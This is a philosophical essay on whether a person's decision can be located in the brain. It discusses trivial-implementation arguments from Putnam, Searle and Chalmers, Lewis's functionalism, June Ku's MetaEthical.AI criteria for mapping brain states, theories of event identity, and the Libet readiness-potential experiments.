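If we can group physical states however we like, it is very easy to map them onto the steps of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. If 0 stands for "deliberating" and 1 for "chosen", the rock counts as having made two decisions under this mapping.

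Hilary Putnam made this into a general argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an algorithm without inputs that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let "a" mean that the rock is in any of the physical states it passes through in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and let "b" mean that it is in any of those from the second, fourth or sixth. The rock then goes through the sequence abababa, which matches the algorithm's alternation if we map a to A and b to B.

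The recipe works for any algorithm without inputs. We write out the states the algorithm would pass through, label the rock's minutes to match, and group the minutes that share a label. If having a mind just means running the right algorithm, then rocks have minds, so Putnam concluded that such algorithms can't be the foundation of a theory of mind. More worrying for Marta, the same recipe applied to her brain would give us a map on which she settled on the hospital at noon on Tuesday.

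John Searle made a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. According to Searle, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He says nobody could build a carburettor out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect, but a computer could be built out of them because it needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s.

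Searle expects that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, but he thinks this wouldn't help, because an observer would still have to assign computational roles to the physical states. On his view, we can't discover that a brain is running an algorithm the way we discover that a heart pumps blood.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock merely happened to go from a to b. To implement the algorithm, it would have to go to b whenever it was in a, however it got there, and a change in the weather at 12:03 could have sent it somewhere else. The map also covers only the states that the rock actually visits, whereas an algorithm for Marta's decision has to specify what she would do if the hospital doubled its offer, even if it never does. The rock mirrors what computer scientists call a trace, the sequence of states in a single run, and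 Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life would also mirror a trace.

Adding these "what if" requirements isn't enough, and Chalmers shows why with a modified rock. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. We map the clock's successive readings, with the dial at 1, to one run of an algorithm that takes no input. If that run never visits some state, we map the readings with the dial at 2 to a run that starts there, and so on until we have covered every state. All the transitions are now reliable, and we can do the same for any other algorithm that takes no input, so the rock counts as implementing all of them.

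Algorithms with inputs are harder to implement trivially, but a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs can implement any algorithm whose outward behaviour it shares. One of Chalmers's examples is a device that always prints 0. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements a program that laboriously tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. By the same reasoning, if Marta had an impulsive twin who would take the same job as her in every possible situation, the twin would need only a dial and a record of inputs to count as having gone through Marta's deliberation.

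So Chalmers moves to algorithms whose states have parts. A state of Marta's decision might consist of her credence that the start-up will survive, the values she puts on the outcomes, and whether she has settled on an option. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the algorithm requires. If someone could raise her credence from 0.6 to 0.7 without changing her values, she should switch from favouring the hospital to favouring the start-up.

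Pooling states no longer works, because each part has to behave correctly in combination with every setting of the others. The only way to get around this is for every part to record the whole previous state. A system with three parts would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which is impossible for a rock.

On Chalmers's account, it is a matter of fact whether a wall meets these conditions, and it almost certainly doesn't. This seems to me a good answer to Putnam but only a partial answer to Searle, because someone still has to say that one of the regions holds a *credence*, just as someone had to say which label went with the moving hand. Once we have said what a credence has to do, though, we can be wrong about where it is.

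Other philosophers restrict the maps in different ways. Jack Copeland objects that Putnam chooses the algorithm first and then divides up the rock's states to fit it. An experimenter can avoid this by using half the trials to choose a map and the rest to test it. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires physical states that share a label to resemble one another. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) require each of these states to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its label does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the warming rock fails this test because one can also tell from its temperature whether it is passing through its first 0 or its second.

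### What Chalmers leaves open

The four-state brain meets Chalmers's conditions on both the original map and the reversed one, as long as its transitions are reliable and it isn't connected to a hand. His conditions exclude false implementations but can leave more than one genuine implementation.

Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several algorithms, and he expects the brain to implement a great many, at different levels of detail. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to run different complex algorithms at the same time. Marta's brain might then implement one algorithm that reaches "chosen" at nine o'clock and another that reaches it at a quarter past. Which event was her decision would depend on which algorithm we meant.

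The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. Chalmers mentions computers with virtual memory, where a value can move between physical locations while the program runs. Credences in the brain could similarly be spread out or move around, and he leaves open how far one can relax the requirement before rocks again count as implementing computations.

Capacities that the brain never uses also raise a puzzle. Suppose a surgeon disables whatever in Marta's brain would have handled a doubled offer from the hospital. No such offer comes, and on Tuesday evening her brain goes through exactly the states it would have gone through anyway. On Chalmers's account, it no longer implements the same algorithm, yet it is hard to believe that she didn't decide. Tim Maudlin raised a problem of this kind about consciousness in 1989, and Chalmers says it needs separate treatment. Bishop (2002),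 in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an algorithm, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers could agree with that, but he and Bishop differ over whether a trace is enough.

A decision probably requires some unused capacities, since someone who would have taken the start-up job whatever anyone offered her was hardly deliberating. But it needn't require all of them.

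### Lewis and the filler of a role

David Lewis started from what everyone already believes about the mind. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who says that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder and describes what each of them did. The detective doesn't name them, but anyone who finds three people who fit the story knows who did it.

Lewis treats ordinary beliefs about the mind as a story of this kind. For decisions, the method goes roughly like this:

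1. Collect the platitudes. Deliberation leads to decisions, a decision ends deliberation, what people decide depends on what they believe and want, and people usually go on to do what they decided to do.
2. Replace the mental terms with variables. There is some x that w leads to and that ends w, that depends on y and z, and that usually causes the corresponding act.
3. Find out which physical states are related in this way. Whatever takes the place of x is the decision.

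Replacing all the terms together avoids the circle of explaining decisions by deliberation and deliberation by decisions. Lewis required only that most of the platitudes be true.

In the four-state brain, the state that follows deliberation and moves the hand is 2 or 4, as on the original map. By Lewis's method, it was reasonable to consider the hand because leading to action is part of the ordinary idea of a choice. We can also use the method to work out what to look for in a brain without first writing down an algorithm.

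A problem arises when different brain events fill different parts of a decision's role. Suppose one event in Marta's brain stopped her deliberating on Tuesday evening, and another, an hour later, established the lasting commitment that led her to sign on Thursday. Each fits some of the platitudes, but the platitudes don't determine which event matters more. In 1972 Lewis thought that if two sets of people fitted the detective's story equally well, "X" would name nobody. By that standard, "Marta's decision" might name nothing, which seems too strict. It may be better to call the phrase vague between the two events.

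### Ku's criteria

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI contains an unusually explicit proposal for choosing among maps. Ku wrote it as a computer program meant to let an artificial intelligence work out what people value. Nobody could run it on Marta, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain, according to Ku's introduction to the project, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*.

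Ku describes the approach as combining Chalmers's account of implementation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating something as a rational agent and asking which beliefs and desires would make sense of what it does. The map has to satisfy the two-route condition for the brain's responses to all possible inputs. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* then lists four further criteria.

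By the compression criterion, a good decision algorithm gives a short description of how the brain gets from one state to the next. Putnam's map does badly because it has to list the rock's physical states for each minute, so it gets longer the longer the rock exists. The rule "odd states are deliberating" stays short however long the brain runs. A similar proposal by Millhouse (2019) favours the map that needs the shortest program to get from the physical description to the computational one. The reversed map is just as short as the original, so compression gives no reason to prefer either.

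The credences a map assigns should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Other things being equal, a map that gives Marta a credence of 0.7 that the start-up will survive and 0.3 that it will fail is better than one that gives her 0.7 and 0.6.

*Instrumental rationality.* The agent should choose what serves her values, given her credences. This extends to what Ku calls higher-order utility functions, which concern what to value and how to decide. A map on which Marta takes the job she herself considers worse does badly on this criterion. But many combinations of credences and utilities make her choice sensible, so the criterion rules out some maps but leaves more than one.

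The algorithm should be *ambitious*, meaning that it should explain as much of the brain as possible. Without this requirement, we could label every brain state "undecided" and use an algorithm that never leaves that state. The two routes would always agree, and the description would be very short.

The criterion of rationality rules out interpretations that the other criteria allow. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour and simplicity together can't determine what an agent wants unless we know how rational the agent is. Marta may want the start-up job and be good at getting what she wants, or she may dread it and consistently choose what she dreads. Both descriptions predict the same choices and are about equally simple. Ku uses more than behaviour, because the map must also fit the brain's internal causes, but someone could relabel those as well. The criterion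 of rationality excludes the second description by favouring interpretations on which people make sense.

### Discovering a decision or choosing a description

One could object that this preference belongs to the interpreter. A being that could predict the activity of every neuron in Marta's head would not need to say that she decided anything, so perhaps "decision" is just a convenient concept for creatures with less computing power.

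In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he orders shares, but who don't see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with different movements and words. Dennett argues that they would be missing a real pattern. Ku is also a realist, and holds that physical states that play the right role really are beliefs and desires.

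This is convincing when one map is much better than its rivals. A map of Marta's brain that predicts how she would respond to new salaries, new evidence and a call from her father captures something real about how her brain works, whereas Putnam's map tells us nothing about how the rock works. It is less convincing when the maps are close. The length of a map's shortest description depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible if one map is vastly simpler but could easily reverse the order of two maps that differ by a few symbols. Anyone who combines four criteria also has to decide how much coherence to give up for how much compression, and the facts about Marta's brain don't determine that choice.

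We can compare rival maps by checking whether their predictions differ. If one map has Marta settled at nine o'clock and another at a quarter past, they should give different predictions about what a new offer at ten past nine would have done. Then at most one of them is right, even if nobody ran the test. If their predictions match in every such case, as those of the original and reversed maps do before we add the hand, we are only choosing how to describe what happened.

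### Reports as evidence for a map

When Marta says "I've just decided", her brain is moving her lips and tongue, so a complete map has to account for her speech just as it accounts for her hand movements. It is more controversial to assume that what she says is *true*, and to count it against a map if the map implies that she is wrong.

In a comment about consciousness, Ku argues that if we can interpret someone either as speaking falsely nearly all the time or as often speaking the truth, we need a compelling reason to conclude that they nearly always speak falsely. The same reasoning would favour ways of mapping brain events to decisions on which people usually decide when they say they do.

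Sometimes reports can correct the other criteria. The interpretation that makes the shoppers in the stockings study most rational is that they like things on the right. If we take them at their word, they wanted good stockings and had a bias they didn't know about, which is surely closer to the truth. But the participants in the choice blindness experiments were just as sincere, and a map that made their reports true would be a bad one.

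Reports of timing are harder to use. Suppose the four-state brain produces the report "I'm deciding now" as it enters states 1 and 3. On the reversed map, the report is true every time, and the hand moves one step after the decision. On the original map, the hand moves at once, and the report comes one step late. Both delays are plausible. Preferring the reversed map because it makes the reports true means assuming that speech has no delay and movement does.

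An investigator who chooses a map in this way also can't use it to show that people introspect accurately, since the agreement was built in. Testing the map on fresh trials won't fix this, because a report that is always one step late will be late on those trials too. A better method would be to find the map without the reports, from how the brain responds to new information and what the person does, and then check whether the reports agree with it.

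The weight the reports deserve also depends on how people know their decisions. An investigator could correct for the lag in Armstrong's monitor if it were fairly steady. If Carruthers is right, choosing a map that makes the reports true could lead the investigator to match decisions to the brain events behind inner speech.

An investigator who gives weight to reports might also treat the squeezes that the hypnotised participants disowned differently from the ones they made on request. The experimenters could have learned more by offering the participants a reason to keep still, such as money, and seeing whether they squeezed anyway.

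## Can an introspected decision be the same event as a brain event?

Suppose investigators studied Marta's brain without relying on anything she said, and found an event at nine on Tuesday evening that fills the role of a decision. It ended her deliberation, new offers had less effect on her after it, and it led her to sign on Thursday. At about the same time, Marta thought, "So that's my decision." The investigators could be right about the event's role, but Marta could have been thinking about a different event. For instance, she might have been thinking about silently saying "the start-up", which she did a moment after the event they found.

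To find out whether a person's introspected decision is the same event as an event in her brain, we need to know what would make them one event. We also need to know how her thought about the decision could be about anything in her brain, since she has no idea what her neurons are doing.

### Particular events and kinds of event

In *Mental and Physical Events*, McGinn uses Superman to distinguish the identity of particular things from the identity of properties. Superman and Clark Kent are one man, although being a flying man and being a journalist are different properties. Token identity is a claim about particulars, such as the claim that Marta's decision on Tuesday is the same event as one in her brain. Type identity says that deciding is a certain kind of brain activity, so anyone who decides anything has activity of that kind.

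Type identity is a much stronger claim than token identity. Marta's brain might use one group of neurons to settle on a job and another to settle on a sandwich, and an octopus might decide with a nervous system quite unlike hers. Schneider recounts that this possibility, known as multiple realisability, led philosophers to turn from type identity to token identity as the more plausible view. Each of these decisions could still be some physical event, which is all that token identity requires.

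### Davidson's test and Kim's

In 1969 Donald Davidson proposed that events are the same if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. Mellor (1998), in *Events and facts*, gives the example of a headache, which would be the same event as something in the brain if the two shared all their causes and effects. The start-up's accounts were among the causes of Marta's decision, and her signature was among its effects. The brain event at nine is her decision if it has all the same causes and effects.

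Davidson's test requires the decision and the brain event to share every cause and effect. If they are the same event, and the brain event slightly increased blood flow to part of her brain, then her decision did too. People often cause things they know nothing about, so this is less odd than it sounds. In one of Davidson's examples, a man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. A dualist, though, would say that the brain event affected the blood flow and the decision didn't. Davidson's test can't settle this disagreement, because to know whether the decision affected the blood flow, we would already have to know whether it was the brain event.

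The test also distinguishes events by means of other events, which seems circular. Mellor suggests that we may first need to identify some events through people and things, as in "Hume's death". Davidson eventually dropped the test in favour of W. V. Quine's, on which events are the same if they occupy the same place and time. But Quine's test seems to count different events as one. Davidson had himself raised the case of a metal ball that warms up while it rotates, where the test would make the warming and the rotation the same event. Similarly, if the tissue involved in Marta's decision also warmed slightly at nine, the test would make the warming and the decision one event.

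Jennifer Hornsby (2015) has a more basic worry about how philosophers think of causes here. In *Causality and "the mental"*, she argues that many ordinary causal truths are about things that act, including people. If Marta herself brought about her signature, comparing the causes and effects of events may leave out the cause we most naturally mention.

Jaegwon Kim's test looks inside the event. For Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time, which he writes as [x, P, t]. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* gives his condition for identity:

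[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

For Marta, the events to compare might be:

- [Marta, settling on the start-up, nine o'clock]
- [Marta, having a group of neurons whose firing rate crosses a threshold, nine o'clock]

The object and the time match, so whether Marta's decision is the brain event depends on whether settling on the start-up is the same property as having neurons that cross the threshold. Kim gives no general rule for when properties are the same, as Myles Brand complained. But anyone who thinks that an octopus could have the first property without the second must conclude that the properties differ, and so that the decision isn't the brain event. Kim's test therefore makes token identity depend on a form of type identity. *Mental Events* uses an account of this sort to argue that mental events are not physical events.

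Kim's critics reply that his test distinguishes too many events. It makes Brutus's stabbing of Caesar a different event from his killing of Caesar, and it might also make Sebastian's stroll a different event from his leisurely stroll. Kim answered that the leisurely stroll includes the stroll. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a table includes its top because the table also has other parts, but the leisurely stroll has no part that the stroll lacks.

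Jonathan Bennett thinks Kim has confused events with facts. "Quisling's betrayal of Norway" names an event, while "Quisling's betraying Norway" names the fact that he betrayed it. It is one fact that Marta decided and another that her neurons crossed a threshold, since her friend knows the first and has never heard of the second. It doesn't follow that two events took place. Even someone who accepts Kim's picture of events can say that the descriptions of Marta and her neurons pick out a single property, one of them in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) describes this move for Caesar's death and his violent death. Bennett's distinction is convincing, and it explains why "her decision was a burst of firing" can sound absurd and still be true.

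A harder problem for token identity concerns what a decision is *about*. Marta's decision could not have been a decision to take the hospital job, because that would have been a different decision. But perhaps the same burst of firing could have occurred in a brain with different connections, where it would have led her to take the hospital job. If so, the burst has a property that the decision lacks, and they can't be the same event. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, trace this tension to Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge. A commenter on June Ku's talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, made the similar point that what a brain values seems to depend partly on its surroundings, so nearly identical brains could value different things.

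A defender of token identity can answer that a burst in a differently connected brain would have been a different event, however similar it looked under a microscope. Or they can answer that the same burst could have been a decision about something else, much as Clark Kent could have been a plumber. The tests can't settle which answer is right, because they determine which actual events are the same, not what an event could have been. Kim himself allows that Sebastian's stroll could have taken place a little earlier. The dissertation *Keeping Modality in Mind* (2000) defends token identity against "token dualist" challenges.

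### The problem of grain

Hornsby (1981), in *Which physical events are mental events?*, asks in her title something that is difficult even for people who are sure that every mental event is physical. A great deal happens in a brain at nine o'clock. Suppose that activity in favour of the start-up begins to build 0.3 seconds before nine, crosses a threshold at nine, and takes another 0.2 seconds to spread and settle. (These numbers are invented.) One neuron, firing just before nine, tips the group over the threshold. At least three events could then be Marta's decision:

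| Candidate | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | one neuron fires | about a thousandth of a second |
| Threshold crossing | the average firing rate of a group of neurons passes a set level | an instant |
| Whole process | activity builds, crosses the threshold and spreads | half a second |

The spike is the least plausible candidate. If that neuron had stayed silent, another would probably have tipped the group over a few thousandths of a second later, and Marta would have made the same choice. In *Fodor sobre realizabilidad múltiple y fisicalismo no reductivo*, Bermúdez and Cahen see no prospect of reducing mental events to the firing patterns of individual neurons. They consider average firing rates and local field potentials (voltages in the tissue around many neurons) more plausible.

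The crossing has the advantage of being momentary, as Mele says decisions are. Philosophers often distinguish achievements, such as reaching the top of a mountain, from accomplishments, such as climbing it. Deciding seems to be an achievement. "It took her a week to decide" means that Marta deliberated for a week, just as "it took her three hours to reach the top" means that a climber climbed for three hours. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers doubt whether we can learn what kinds of events exist from how we use verbs.

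The crossing also does little by itself. If the activity had collapsed a millisecond after nine, Marta would have gone on deliberating, and it would be strange to say that she had briefly decided. Someone could reply that a climber reaches the summit even if the wind blows her off at once, but the comparison is imperfect because settling a question seems to require that it stay settled for at least a moment.

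By Davidson's test, the crossing and the whole process are different events, because the build-up before nine is a cause of the crossing but only a part of the process. Marta's decision therefore can't be both. The test is less helpful in choosing between them, since she read the accounts before either began and signed after both had ended. Finding out exactly when new offers stopped affecting her choice might not help either, because someone who thinks her decision was the crossing and someone who thinks it was the whole process could both predict the result.

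Another difficulty concerns counting. It makes sense to say that Superman and Clark Kent are the same person because "person" is a sortal, a noun that tells us how to count the things it applies to. In *Events, sortals, and the mind–body problem*, Marcus argues that events, too, can be identical only if they are the same *something*, and that this seriously threatens token identity. "Event" may not be a suitable sortal, since nobody can say how many events took place in Marta's head in the last minute. A functionalist could suggest "decision" instead. If whatever fills the role of a decision is a decision, then the thing Marta thought of and the thing the investigators found may be the same decision.

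### How "this decision" could refer

Marta doesn't think in terms of neurons when she thinks "this decision", but J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) explains how her thought might still be about them. Smart suggested that someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when he sees an orange in good light. He called such descriptions topic-neutral because they leave open whether the something is physical. Armstrong treated mental states generally as states apt to bring about certain behaviour. On this approach, Marta's thought might mean that something has happened in her that has ended her wondering and will probably get her to sign. Either a brain event or an event in an immaterial soul could make that true.

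This account explains why Marta can think about a brain event without knowing any neuroscience. But her description fits whatever fills the role, so it doesn't determine whether she is thinking about the crossing or the whole process. The account may also require too much of her thought, because she would still have been thinking about the same event if the start-up had gone bankrupt on Wednesday and she had never signed anything.

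Perhaps her thought points to the event without describing it. *Science and the Phenomenal* (Ismael, 1999) develops this idea for experiences such as pain. Suppose she is sitting at a corner table in a café, and her map gives the table's coordinates as (c, b). She can't be mistaken about being *here*, in the sense that she can always point to the spot, but she can be mistaken about being at (c, b). Knowing one of these facts doesn't settle the other. Yet nobody thinks that "here" is a private place, separate from (c, b) and temporarily attached to it.

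Ismael thinks that a pain and the firing of certain nerve fibres are related in the same way. A person who learns which physical event is her pain learns how to line up her map with the world, and she could lack this knowledge even if the map were complete. Likewise, Marta could read a complete account of her brain and not know which event she had been thinking of, but her ignorance wouldn't show that the account had left out her decision. The comparison doesn't show that her decision is on the map, though. We already know that every "here" is a place, whereas the dualist disputes that every decision is a brain event.

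Pointing doesn't remove the problem of grain either. "Here" could mean the table, the café or the whole town. Ismael accepts that nothing in a pointing finger shows whether someone means the object in front of it, the finger itself or a spot two kilometres to the north. Pointing works in practice because people instinctively respond to it in the same way. Pointing out a property also relies on a shared sense of which experiences are similar. But Marta's friends can't follow her inner pointing. If she is like Mele, who noticed no decision before he flexed his wrist, she may have no distinctive experience to point to.

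A review of Ismael's later book, *The Situated Self*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her example of the red "you are here" dot on a shopping mall map. The dot refers to a place partly by being at that place. A thought about a pain might similarly refer to the pain by occurring with it. That is less likely for a decision. If the decision lasts only a moment, it is probably over by the time Marta thinks about it. "This decision" then means something like "the one just now", and which decision she has in mind depends on a memory or on some effect the decision left behind.

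Ku combines pointing with description. According to the abstract of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, the content of thought starts with sense data that "primitively refer to their own occurrence", and all other content comes from combining these logically and causally. Ku thinks the simplest minds refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain can refer to other things once the best explanation of its reasoning involves attributing to it thoughts such as "the cause of this and that sensory state".

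Marta's decision isn't a sense datum, so on this account she would presumably think of it as the cause of one, such as her silent "the start-up" or a feeling of relief. But inner speech has a long chain of causes, including the crossing, the build-up and her reading of the accounts. She would have to mean a more specific cause, such as the one that ended her deliberation, and that could again be either the crossing or the whole process.

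Ku also distinguishes a phrase's referent from its intension, which is roughly a function from possible worlds to the phrase's referent in each. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, but their intensions differ. "The event that ended my deliberation" refers to a brain event in a purely physical world, but could refer to a non-physical event in a dualist world. Marta can use the phrase correctly without knowing which kind of world she lives in.

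### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, who writes about agency and decision theory, thinks cases like this cause trouble for physicalism. People talked about water long before chemistry. They couldn't have known whether it was H₂O or some other compound, XYZ, and the formulas would have meant little to them. People could define water by its formula, and reinterpret earlier uses of the word, only after chemists discovered that formula. Until then, people who wondered what water was made of had to talk about both water and chemical substances, and judge which substance fitted.

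Taylor thinks mental concepts such as imagination are still at this stage. The concept of a decision presumably is too. She argues that people already use these concepts, including to judge proposed physical definitions, so a philosophy that allows only physical definitions can't describe its own progress. She doesn't claim that physicalism is false.

One reply is that "water" referred to H₂O all along. People can refer to a thing without knowing what it is, and how they do this is a question about language, not about water. Smart had made a similar point about lightning, which people could talk about without knowing anything about electricity. Another critic suggested that "that bottle contains water" is short for "that bottle contains H₂O if the H₂O theory is true, and XYZ if the XYZ theory is true". Taylor answered that a theory has to be true *of* something, in this case water, so the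 longer sentence still relies on the everyday concept.

Critics also told Taylor that she had found limits on what people can refer to, not on what exists. In *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*, she replies that anyone who says there may be things nobody can refer to has just referred to them. A reader countered that there are more real numbers than finite expressions, so most real numbers have no name, yet mathematicians talk about them as a class. Taylor answers that "the objective world" is supposed to be a single thing, not a class.

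In the same essay, Taylor allows that people in the past could have referred vaguely to things that science would understand in 500 years, even though they had no concepts for them. This helps Taylor's opponents, because if it is true, Marta can refer to a threshold crossing without having the concept of one. Her lack of a physical definition is then no evidence against token identity.

Taylor's objection works better against the idea that neuroscientists could do without the everyday concept of deciding. Another critic asked her to imagine intelligent creatures in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An observer could use the rules alone to explain everything the creatures do, including their talk about their own decisions. Taylor replied that the observer starts with only a grid and needs the everyday concept to find any decisions in it. She is right,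 and choosing an implementation map raises the same problem. But the decisions the observer finds may still be nothing more than patterns of cells.

### One match, several or none

If exactly one brain event fits what Marta had in mind, an identity theorist will say this event is her decision. Functionalists hold that a state is a decision because of the role it plays. Those who follow Lewis identify her decision with the event that fills the role, while others say the event *realises* her decision without being identical to it. *Constitution, realization and identity* also considers constitution, the relation many philosophers think a lump of clay has to a statue. An experiment could hardly tell these relations apart, because the decision and the brain event would occur together in every case. McGinn doubts that anyone really understands token identity, and in *Mental Ontology* calls himself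 a "mysterian" about it.

A dualist can also accept the match. Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, notes that both sides agree that conscious states are associated with brain states but disagree about whether they are identical. Even a physical description of the event may not settle the matter. Davidson counted a mental event as physical if it had such a description, but critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Token-Identity and Minimal Materialism* object that an event could have one and still include an immaterial mind's thinking as a part. The best reason to prefer identity is economy, since it needs no extra laws to link brain events to separate decisions. Identity also makes it easy to see how Marta's decision could move her hand. Eliminativists, who hold that there are no such things as decisions, would find even one good match hard to explain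 away.

Several equally good matches are a problem for identity. Marta's decision can't be both the crossing and the whole process, because those are different events. Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, argues that a disposition can have several realisers at once, and that this is as serious a problem for token identity as multiple realisability is for type identity. How serious it is for Marta's decision depends on how much the candidates differ. Two processes that start a thousandth of a second apart are like two ways of drawing the edge of a cloud, and we can accept not knowing which is meant. The crossing and the half-second process differ more. If her phone buzzed a tenth of a second before nine, it buzzed before the crossing but during the process, so whether she decided after hearing it depends on which of the two was her decision.

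Functionalists who say that brain events realise decisions can allow several events to realise one decision. A dualist might argue that Marta made a single decision, that her brain contains several candidates, and that her decision is therefore none of them. But her impression of a single event is weak evidence, because her thought may be too coarse to tell the candidates apart. Eliminativists could say that the concept of a decision is too crude for science. It may be, but decisions could still exist, just as mountains exist even though nobody can say exactly where one ends.

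There might also be no match. Ismael compares the mind to a running computer program. An engineer who inspected the hardware while someone used a word processor might find nothing that looked like what the program was doing, even though saving a file is a real event. Marta's decision could be like this. A functionalist would then say that her brain implements it in a way no scan would reveal. An identity theorist could still identify it with a huge, scattered collection of physical changes, but the claim would be hard to test. If nothing in her brain played the role of a decision, a functionalist would have to conclude that Marta hadn't decided, however sure she was that she had.

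A dualist who welcomed that result would have to say whether the non-physical decision moved anything physical. If it moved Marta's hand, it affected how matter moves, and Ismael argues that anything that does so is detectable and becomes part of what physics has to explain. If it moved nothing, it didn't cause her to say that she had decided, so her report is no evidence that it occurred.

Eliminativists would compare decisions to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. In such cases, Ku prefers to say we have discovered that something is different from what we thought. This adds nothing to what exists, since it only allows another name for some combination of physical things. Which response is better depends on how much of a decision's role survives. Suppose Marta's deliberation ended gradually over Tuesday evening, with no moment at which she settled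 the question. Mele's momentary action would be missing, but Marta would still have finished deliberating, and she would have signed because of how her deliberation ended. Most people would still say she decided on Tuesday. The eliminativist would have a much better case, at least about Tuesday, if she would have signed whatever happened in her brain that evening and her sense of having settled the question came entirely from her inner speech.

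## Does a decision begin in the brain before the person is aware of it?

Suppose Marta's investigators could find out when her brain settled on the start-up and when she became aware of that decision. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tried to find both times for a much simpler decision, when to flex a wrist. Their result is the best-known evidence that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

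### The clock and the wrist

They worked with six college students, though one student's brain signals were too weak to be of much use. A trial went like this:

1. The student leaned back in a lounge chair, heard a tone, relaxed for a few seconds and looked at the centre of a small round screen.
2. A spot of light began to circle the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but it took only 2.56 seconds to go round. Each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms).
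3. After one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters asked the students to let the urge appear on its own, without planning.
4. Electrodes on the forearm registered when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's voltage.
5. A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been when he or she first became aware of wanting to move. This time is called W.

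The experimenters also described this experience to the students as an "urge", "intention" or "decision", but the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". Since an urge isn't a decision, W may not be the time of a decision.

The brain signal of interest was the readiness potential, a slow negative change in scalp voltage that appears, on average, before self-initiated movements. It is hard to see in a single trial, so a computer lined up the recordings of 40 movements by the start of muscle activity and averaged them. Each series therefore produced 40 reports of W but only one readiness potential. For movements without planning, the averages were roughly as follows:

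| Time before the muscle became active | Event |
|---|---|
| 550 ms | The averaged readiness potential begins |
| 200 ms | W |
| 0 ms | The muscle becomes active |

The readiness potential began about 350 ms before W on average, and at least 150 ms before it. In series where the students had planned some of their movements, the average gap was about 800 ms.

In separate series, the students reported when they felt themselves move, or when they felt a faint pulse delivered to the hand at an unpredictable time. They put W well before their awareness of moving, so they weren't just reporting when they moved. The pulses let the experimenters see how accurately each student could use the clock.

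### From an earlier signal to an earlier decision

Other laboratories have also found that the readiness potential begins before W. But to conclude that the brain decides first, we need two further premises:

1. The readiness potential begins before W.
2. The brain decides to move when the readiness potential begins.
3. W is when the person first becomes aware of that decision.
4. So the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

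If decisions are brain events, we should expect them to happen in the brain, and Armstrong's account also leads us to expect a short delay before awareness. But 350 ms is long, given that the students could time a pulse on the skin with an average error of only about 50 ms.

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is narrower than it seems. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) point out in *The performance of mind* that the students had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began. They had agreed to the task and knew what movement to make, and they had left only the exact moment open. In Mele's terms, they already had a distal intention. If Marta decides on Tuesday to sign a job contract on Thursday, and her brain begins to move the pen half a second before she notices an urge to write, it doesn't follow that she unconsciously decided to take the job.

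### Is the readiness potential a decision?

Libet himself thought that the readiness potential marked the initiation of a movement, and that a person could still veto the movement afterwards. *Free will beyond confusion* makes this point with someone who feels a desire to pour juice over another person's sweater and then doesn't do it. If people often stop at this stage, it is doubtful that they had settled on acting. (Someone could still say that they decided and then changed their minds.)

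Similar potentials also seem to occur when nobody has decided to move. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) reviews studies that found them before people chose not to move, and before expected events that required no movement. In one experiment, such a potential began at least 600 ms before a cue told people when to move and which hand to use, so they could not yet have decided on a hand. Conversely, some self-paced movements have no readiness potential before them. Guggisberg and Mottaz think the readiness potential may reflect general attention and expectation. They also cite evidence that it begins earlier when people are asked to attend to their decisions, in which case the clock task may itself have widened the gap.

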